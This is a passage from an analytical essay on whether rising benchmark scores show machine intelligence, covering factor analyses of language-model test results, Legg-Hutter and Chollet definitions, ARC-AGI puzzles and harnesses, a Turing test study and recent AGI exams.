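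Pinker's digit program can't explain these results. If language models were collections of separate tricks, a model's mathematics score would predict little about its reading score, yet the two are correlated. Roitblat writes that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines because the training data includes so many similar tests. That may be true of models' scores on human IQ tests, but it doesn't mean that a model's results on one test predict nothing about its results on another.

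The rest of the structure differs from the human one. Based on a standard theory of human abilities, Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to fall into four groups: reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. But a model with these four groups gave negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one extra factor, covering both reading and knowledge, fitted acceptably.

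The knowledge tests on law and ethics, on health and on miscellaneous subjects were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. By Kearns's second check, correlations this high give no reason to say that a model has medical knowledge in particular rather than knowledge in general.

The general factor makes it possible to roughly predict a model's score on one test from its score on another. With a correlation of 0.73, a model that is two standard deviations above the average model on one test should be about 1.5 above it on the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern. But the prediction only compares a model with other models, not with people. GPT-4 Turbo did far better than most people on verbal comprehension and far worse on perceptual reasoning, yet it could have been above the average chatbot on both.

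The third premise of the argument from rising scores must therefore be weaker. A high score suggests that a language model will do well, compared with other language models, on other text-based tests. It doesn't show that the model has the abilities of a person with the same score.

### Intelligence, knowledge or size

The general factor could simply reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of weights. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion weights and more slowly after that.

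Kearns examined this explanation with a larger sample, using results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. When this benchmark was made, no language model had beaten the average human rater on any of its tasks. The tasks included counting objects, detecting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of code would draw.

One factor explained 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. Kearns concluded that Ilić and Gignac's general factor was best explained as a stand-in for size. When he related ability to score with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line and included size in the calculation, three smaller factors replaced the large one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 percent.

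His own results cast doubt on that conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left out size, he got almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the change of curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the large factor.

Kearns also removed the effect of size from each task, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as high as the one between people's test scores.

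Removing the effect of size doesn't remove the effect of training data. Developers can train two models with seven billion weights on very different amounts of text. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may all measure pre-training compute, the total amount of calculation in a model's initial training, which depends on both its size and the amount of text. They imagine a new benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose makers defend it by showing that models with high scores on other benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks measure compute, this only shows that IntelliBench does too.

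But compute could also be what makes a model intelligent, so finding that it causes high scores doesn't settle what the scores measure. Ilić and Gignac mention research linking more densely packed neurons to greater cognitive ability in animals, and that link is no reason to deny that the animals have the ability.

Accumulated knowledge is a more serious rival explanation. Many of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study cover material a model can learn from text, and none includes matrix puzzles or other pictures. Gignac argued in an earlier paper that language models may show "artificial achievement" rather than intelligence, because their training prepares them so well for the tests. For the same reason, he and Ilić call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects achievement or intelligence.

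The general factor probably reflects more than stored facts. The test most closely tied to it combined algebra, statistics and econometrics, and the extra factor for reading and knowledge accounted for some of the variation in scores that the general factor didn't. But a model can learn methods for solving mathematics problems from its training text, so the general factor could still reflect achievement.

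IQ tests proved useful for people by predicting results on tasks outside the test, and Kearns tried a version of this with models. He estimated the models' abilities from 18 of the 19 tasks. For the remaining task, he used the lowest 80 percent of the scores to work out how much each ability mattered, then predicted the top 20 percent. He repeated this until each task had been left out once.

The predictions based on abilities had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on size alone, and they were better on every task. Kearns squared the errors, so large misses count heavily. The abilities contain useful information that a model's size does not. But every task was multiple-choice and in text, so this is more like predicting one Wechsler subtest from the others than predicting a child's grades.

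## Intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to cope with tasks one hasn't prepared for, so that they don't have to separate a chatbot's intelligence from its accumulated knowledge. The psychologist H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". If he was right, testers should pay more attention to how quickly a system learns something new and less to what it can already do.

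### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to turn this idea into a formula that works for any machine, animal or person. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, the agent picks an action, and the cycle repeats.

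In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

The formula adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence".
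- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

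There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A simple learner that gets half the reward in the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078, which is 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that only tracks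 which actions have led to rewards.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because finding K for an environment would require checking whether any shorter program also describes it. Some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating random programs, testing the agent on the environments they describe, and weighting the results by program length.

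The ranking of agents also depends on the programming language, because an environment that takes few bits to describe in one language may take many in another. Legg and Hutter expect this to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

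The measure is also hard to use for comparing machines with people, because Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. They think some learning algorithms might not score far below people, since much of the human brain specialises in processing what we see, hear and touch. Because a fairly simple algorithm could outscore people, the scores aren't much help in predicting when machines will match people at the things people do.

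### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a measure based on human tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups, but even the fittest couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human intelligence is similarly broad but not universal, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale.

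He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Each task contributes roughly this much:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has already practised. Chollet measures these three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so his full formula can't be calculated either.

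The formula still shows why equal scores can mean different things. Suppose Nora and Omar take the same puzzle test and both get 80 percent. Nora has seen only the instructions and a few examples, while Omar has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. With some made-up numbers:

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
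| Experience | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Result | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Omar's practice counts against him twice, because it adds to his experience and makes the test less new to him. An employer who needs these puzzles solved could hire either of them, but one who doesn't know what next year's tasks will be should prefer Nora.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses his paper in the form of a dialogue. One speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for the argument from rising scores, because the argument's conclusion is only about signs of intelligence.

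### Coloured grids

Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the matching output grid, followed by a new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule, choose the size of the new output grid and fill it in.

To limit the role of prior knowledge, Chollet used no words, numerals or arrows in the puzzles. They rely only on ideas that people seem to be born with, such as that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and that small groups can be counted. To limit the benefit of practice, he gave each puzzle its own rule and kept 200 of the puzzles secret.

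Here is a simplified version of one of his sample puzzles:

| | Shapes in the input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 red Ls, 2 blue crosses, 1 green square | 1 red L |
| Example 2 | 4 yellow Ts, 2 blue crosses, 1 red L | 1 yellow T |
| Example 3 | 2 green squares, 1 yellow T | 1 green square |
| Test | 3 blue crosses, 2 yellow Ts, 1 red L | ? |

In all three examples, the output is the shape that appears most often in the input, so the answer to the test is one blue cross, on a grid just big enough to hold it. One wrong cell would make the whole answer wrong. Copying the red shape would also fit Example 1, but not Example 2, where the input contains a red L and the output is a yellow T.

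As with matrix puzzles, the table simplifies the task by identifying the shapes. Models can receive a grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, and must then find the shapes before they can count them.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

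### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Every game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

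The score depends on the number of actions. If people who finish a level typically need h actions and the AI needs a, then the AI's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people on a level gets 25 percent for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. One that takes fewer can get slightly more than 100 percent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a player who matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent.

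This is a rough version of Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player a little experience with the game. But the formula has no term for what a player knew beforehand, and the player can think for any length of time between actions.

The foundation tested the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that some people solved each one. Most people would not get a perfect score. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

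### How fast the scores rose

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, lasted the longest. In 2020 the best contest entry solved about 20 percent of it by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches made little progress until 2024. Training larger language models barely helped, but reasoning models did much better. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75 percent at about $200 per puzzle and 88 percent at more than $1,000.

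Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 percent, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent, and Google's slower Deep Think version scored 45.1 percent.

On ARC-AGI-3, the leading scores under ARC Prize's own minimal setup were:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
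| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The two July scores come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder. At the release, the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI had all scored below Opus 4.6.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 99.9 percent on the same 55 private games, using a different setup. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores at the end of October. Newer models include Claude Fable 5.2, which leads another ranking according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These models could still improve on the 62.7 percent score, but they have almost no room to improve on the 99.9 percent.

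### What a harness does

The two scores differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it gives the model the current grid, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and returns the result. It also controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input, which matters because the model has no other record of the game.

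ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. After every move, the harness discards the private reasoning that a model writes out before answering. The model keeps only the notes in its visible reply. When OpenAI examined the official setup in July, it also found that the oldest messages disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move and gradually lost its record of the early moves.

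The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it. For Astra, it carries the private reasoning over from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it summarises the old part instead of cutting it off, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had reported that these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. It has an obvious interest in a method that raises its own scores, but ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways itself:

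| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with a lot of it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's lowest score on the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its best on the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent.

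The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what Astra can do as a product. The Provider Adapter setup is also closer to the way people play, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

ARC Prize had a good reason to start with a minimal harness. Outside researchers can write strategies for particular games into a harness, and the score then partly measures the researchers' work. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one public game but stayed at 0 on another. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that gets 100 percent on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. Its perfect score shows no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the harness learns nothing.

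For this reason the foundation doesn't accept results on the 25 public games as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Academic researchers usually have access only to these games. *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) describe systems that play them, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100 percent for a purpose-built system called Tycho. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Astra, because it scored 99.9 percent on private games and the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games.

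### Learning or preparation

An ARC-AGI-3 score is much better evidence of general ability than an IQ score. The private games have unfamiliar rules, and the ARC Prize Foundation designed them to differ from the public ones, so a model can't recall the answers. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

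Astra's notes also look like the product of learning. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for moving a coloured mechanism. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. The testers had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even in games the systems won.

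Developers may still have trained their models for this kind of test. The foundation believes this happened with the first two, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 means green and 6 means magenta. This is ARC's colour code, but the testers had mentioned neither the code nor the test's name in their prompt. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. The private puzzles would then be new to the model, but very similar to puzzles it had trained on.

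The colour code proves that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't prove that practice produced its score. There is no comparable evidence either way for ARC-AGI-3. Practice on invented games would also have to carry over to private games with different rules, and such transfer is a large part of what Chollet means by intelligence. But Astra would then resemble Omar more than Nora.

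Scores rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in the six months after the games came out. A rise that fast could have happened because models were improving at everything or because developers now had a new target.

Astra's play was also expensive. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who completed the game. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

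Whether this counts against Astra's intelligence depends on the definition. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the organisation considers efficiency part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter disagree. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. By the same reasoning, using more power doesn't make Astra less intelligent. Cost matters when forecasting what machines will do in practice, but prices can fall quickly.

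ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. When Chollet introduced the first test, he suggested that a machine that solved it at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and admitted that he hadn't shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test. He also recalled that researchers in the 1970s had hoped progress in chess would lead to broad intelligence, but it didn't.

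### What a fair test would hold fixed

Chollet's conditions for comparing a person's intelligence with a machine's are that both can learn the tasks, reach the same level of skill, and start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent one is then whichever needs less experience to reach that level. He suggested giving the test-taker new examples of a puzzle, with feedback, until it reliably gets them right, and counting how much feedback it needed.

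ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this by counting actions, but other conditions still differ between people and models. The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts but had no notepad, while Astra on the Standard harness had notes but did not retain its reasoning. The testers had at most 30 minutes per game, while ARC Prize doesn't limit how long a model can think. In a third harness, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own maze solver for one of the games. Whoever runs the test could give people the same tools or take them away from the model. They could also easily cap money and computing time if they think these belong in the comparison.

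Prior knowledge is much harder to equalise. Testers cannot remove an adult's decades of experience, which may include many video games, or what a chatbot has learned from more text than anyone could read. The best substitute is probably to test models finished before the test's format became public, so that nobody could have trained them for it.

The March 2026 scores came fairly close to this, although the foundation had already shown three of the games in a July 2025 preview. The models scored below 1 percent, but they were tested on a harness that discarded their reasoning. Astra came out six months after the launch, so its developers had time to prepare. ARC Prize is now working on its next test, and the most informative result will be Astra's score on it without further training and with its memory intact.

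## What all verifiable signs of intelligence would include

The ARC-AGI games test one sign of intelligence, the ability to learn an unfamiliar task. Some people argue from rising scores that machines will soon show all the verifiable signs, but checking this claim requires a list of those signs. Researchers have proposed several lists, and the same chatbot can satisfy one but not another.

### Passing for a person

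The test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 in effect checks for one sign of intelligence. A machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges written messages with it and with a person can't reliably tell which is which. Turing thought this one sign could cover a lot, because the interrogator can ask about almost any human activity.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a Turing test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The results cover 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages each.

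The programs were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They waited about 0.3 seconds per character before sending a message, to imitate typing. The basic prompt for the language models contained the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. A longer version added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and uses slang. It also included instructions to leave out full stops, to usually write fewer than five words at a time and not to pretend to know much about the world.

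A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person:

| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

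Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 percent, the rate that random guessing would produce. This rule is easier to meet in a small sample. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42 percent of its 76 games on Prolific, which is about 1.4 standard errors below 50, so it counts as passing. The same win rate over four times as many games would have clearly failed. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing, and GPT-4.5's 73 percent with the persona is far enough above 50 that it would pass a stricter rule too.

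The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so whoever wrote the prompt arguably deserves part of the credit. Jones and Bergen don't think this sets the prompted model apart, since ELIZA's behaviour also comes from its programmers and a developer could train the persona into a model. But the persona gave GPT-4.5 no new abilities. It mostly told the model to write less and act as if it knew less, and that was enough to take it from losing most of its games to winning most of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence.

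The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators were especially accurate when they chose a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something. A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of the time, so it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness.

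Passing for a person is still a verifiable sign of intelligence, and a chatbot did this in 2025 for five minutes with ordinary judges. Experts with an hour and money at stake might be better at telling it from a person. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can easily write a sonnet, a task from Turing's paper, but argues that something profound is still missing.

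### Ten abilities

A longer list makes it easier to find out what is missing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took theirs from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones based on more than a century of test results. For them, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that is at least as capable as a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points:

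| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
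| Storing long-term memories | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as something appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 can write a page in seconds but gets 3 out of 10 for speed, the same as GPT-4. The speed score covers ten small tasks worth one point each, and both models get the points for reading, writing and arithmetic. Most of the other seven tasks involve pictures, sounds or a mouse pointer, which GPT-5 handles slowly.

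Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, it is harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders may give the same model different marks.

The marks also date from October 2025 and are probably too low for the best models of late 2026. GPT-5 lost points on finding hidden rules and got none for visual reasoning. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game, and GPT-5.6 has solved matrix puzzles from pictures as well as from text. A new grading would be useful, because some research that relies on the definition still uses the 2025 marks, including *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November 2026.

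The most important score is the zero for storing long-term memories. In the sample questions, a user asks the system to name someone it met yesterday, recall the shopping list, or format a balance sheet by a standard they discussed earlier in the week. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had any appreciable ability to do this.

Users of modern chatbots may disagree, because developers can put months of old messages into the model's input, or have a program search saved notes and insert the relevant ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the theory of human abilities leaves the conditions on memory, among other points, to the grader's discretion.

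The workarounds should count in the argument from rising scores, because an observer who gets the right shopping list doesn't need to know where the system kept it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also object that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If that is still true, an observer would eventually notice, and the sign would be missing even if workarounds count.

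### What an average hides

Suppose that a system gets 95 percent on nine of the abilities and 0 percent on long-term memory. Its average is:

(9 × 95 + 0) / 10 = 85.5

A second system that gets 85.5 percent on all ten has the same average. If 80 percent is the level of a well-educated adult, the second system shows all ten signs and the first shows nine. "All" is a condition on the lowest score, so with scores x₁ to x₁₀ and a required level t it means:

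min(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀) ≥ t

Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about their own total, warning that a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power.

Averages also make bad projections. The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or a little over 12 a year. At that rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But the memory mark was 0 both times, so the same projection keeps it at 0, and the total can't pass 90 until that mark rises. It could rise suddenly, as the mark for reasoning did when it went from 0 to 7, but the rise in the total can't be used to predict when.

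The choice of abilities to test matters as much as the rule for combining the scores. The psychologist Kevin McGrew has listed sixteen broad human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and control of movement. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors.

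*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes the opposite view and gives bodily ability half the weight:

generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive abilities) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor ability)

A program with a perfect mind but no body would score 100 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' system and 50 percent under this formula. Both draw on the same theory of human abilities, so we can't use that theory to decide which is right.

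A supporter of the argument can reasonably pick the shorter list, since nobody thinks a paralysed person is less intelligent for being unable to move. People with severe amnesia can also be very intelligent, so general intelligence may not require every sign either. But the argument is that a machine will show all of them. The clearest version of this claim is that, when tested on new tasks, a machine will do as well as an ordinary educated adult, and about as consistently as people do, on every ability on a list fixed beforehand.

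### The last exam and the first

Most benchmarks score the average answer and don't measure consistency. Two recent exams, one with the hardest questions its makers could find and one with some of the easiest, show how much consistency can matter.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring over 90 percent on benchmarks such as MMLU (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. The first scores were very low as a result, and a model didn't have to improve much to do better.

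Scores on Humanity's Last Exam soon rose, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3. Even a perfect score would mean less than the exam's name suggests, because all the questions have short, definite answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on such questions but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

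In November 2026 a team at Google released the opposite kind of test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 elementary prompts with text or pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variations.

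The team graded 18 models in several ways. On single attempts, the best five got 96 to 98 percent right. All five scored 100 percent on the most lenient measure, which requires only one success among repeated attempts. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers all four correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent on this measure, and the lowest score among the dozen models that Kelly and colleagues chart was 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model with 92.4 percent as GPT-6.2 Astra.

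If a model is right with probability p each time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 16 right with probability p¹⁶:

| Accuracy per answer | All 16 right, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 92% |

Going by the last row, a model would have to be right 99.5 percent of the time to score 92.4 percent. None of the models was that accurate. They got 96 to 98 percent of answers right, which would have produced scores of 52 to 72 percent if their mistakes were independent. The actual scores were well above that, so the mistakes must cluster in a few families.

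A model that gets 2 percent of 1,600 answers wrong makes 32 mistakes. If those mistakes were spread at random across 100 families, about 28 families would contain at least one. The best model failed only about 8 in 100 families. If it was also the model with 98 percent accuracy, it made about four mistakes in each family it failed, as it would if it missed one prompt on all four attempts.

This isn't surprising, because nothing about the model changes between attempts. If it can't make out a small letter in a picture, it will probably misread the same letter the next time, and a similar letter in the next variation. Asking again corrects a random error but not this kind of mistake. But a user can learn to avoid a weakness that always appears in the same place.

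Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures with "shock value", meaning that people would find it absurd for such a capable model to get the question wrong. The exam therefore tests known weak spots, so the best chatbot's score of 92.4 percent doesn't mean that it fails at 8 percent of everyday tasks.

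The selection also makes progress harder to interpret. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. Some of that would have appeared even if the models hadn't improved, because a question that one model got wrong through bad luck will probably be answered correctly by the next.

People make mistakes too. Someone who answers simple questions correctly 99 percent of the time, with random slips, would get 16 in a row right only 85 percent of the time. A machine shouldn't have to be more consistent than that to show the signs of human intelligence, although a hospital or an airline may want it to be.

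### Signs outside text

On Humanity's First Exam, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text and symbols. In late 2026 the leading models could usually identify what was in a picture, but several models got the mugs and the neon sign wrong. Models still fail at some visual tasks that most people find easy.

In 2025, AI was better at hearing than at vision. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and most of the marks for its own voice, but none for keeping a rhythm or judging music.

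Bodily skill is the sign with the least evidence. Neither the Turing test nor the ten abilities includes it, so a chatbot could get full marks on both without ever handling an object. The closest task in the ten-ability definition is a visual puzzle about which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. A correct answer shows that a model can identify the path, but closing the suitcase also takes a hand that can feel when the zipper is stuck. Anyone who includes bodily skill in "all" needs to forecast robots as well as chatbots, and none of the IQ scores came from a robot.

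Learning over months means improving with experience, not just remembering facts. A new employee, for example, gets faster, makes fewer mistakes, and stops asking the same questions. A test could give a model and a person the same unfamiliar job for three months and compare how much each improves. The usual tests are far too short for this. The Turing test lasts five minutes, and METR's longest reliable tasks take a skilled person about 16 hours. Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game very well when its harness kept its notes and reasoning, but it had to start over with each new game.

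The evidence on how well AI deals with people is good but narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues test social skill through common sense, reading faces and understanding what other people know, instead of giving it a separate score. One of their questions asks whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4 got no points for this kind of reasoning, while GPT-5 got full marks. GPT-4.5 won over most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, but their conversations lasted only a few minutes. Keeping a friend or running a team takes much longer, and success depends partly on how other people behave later.

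### The case that general intelligence has arrived

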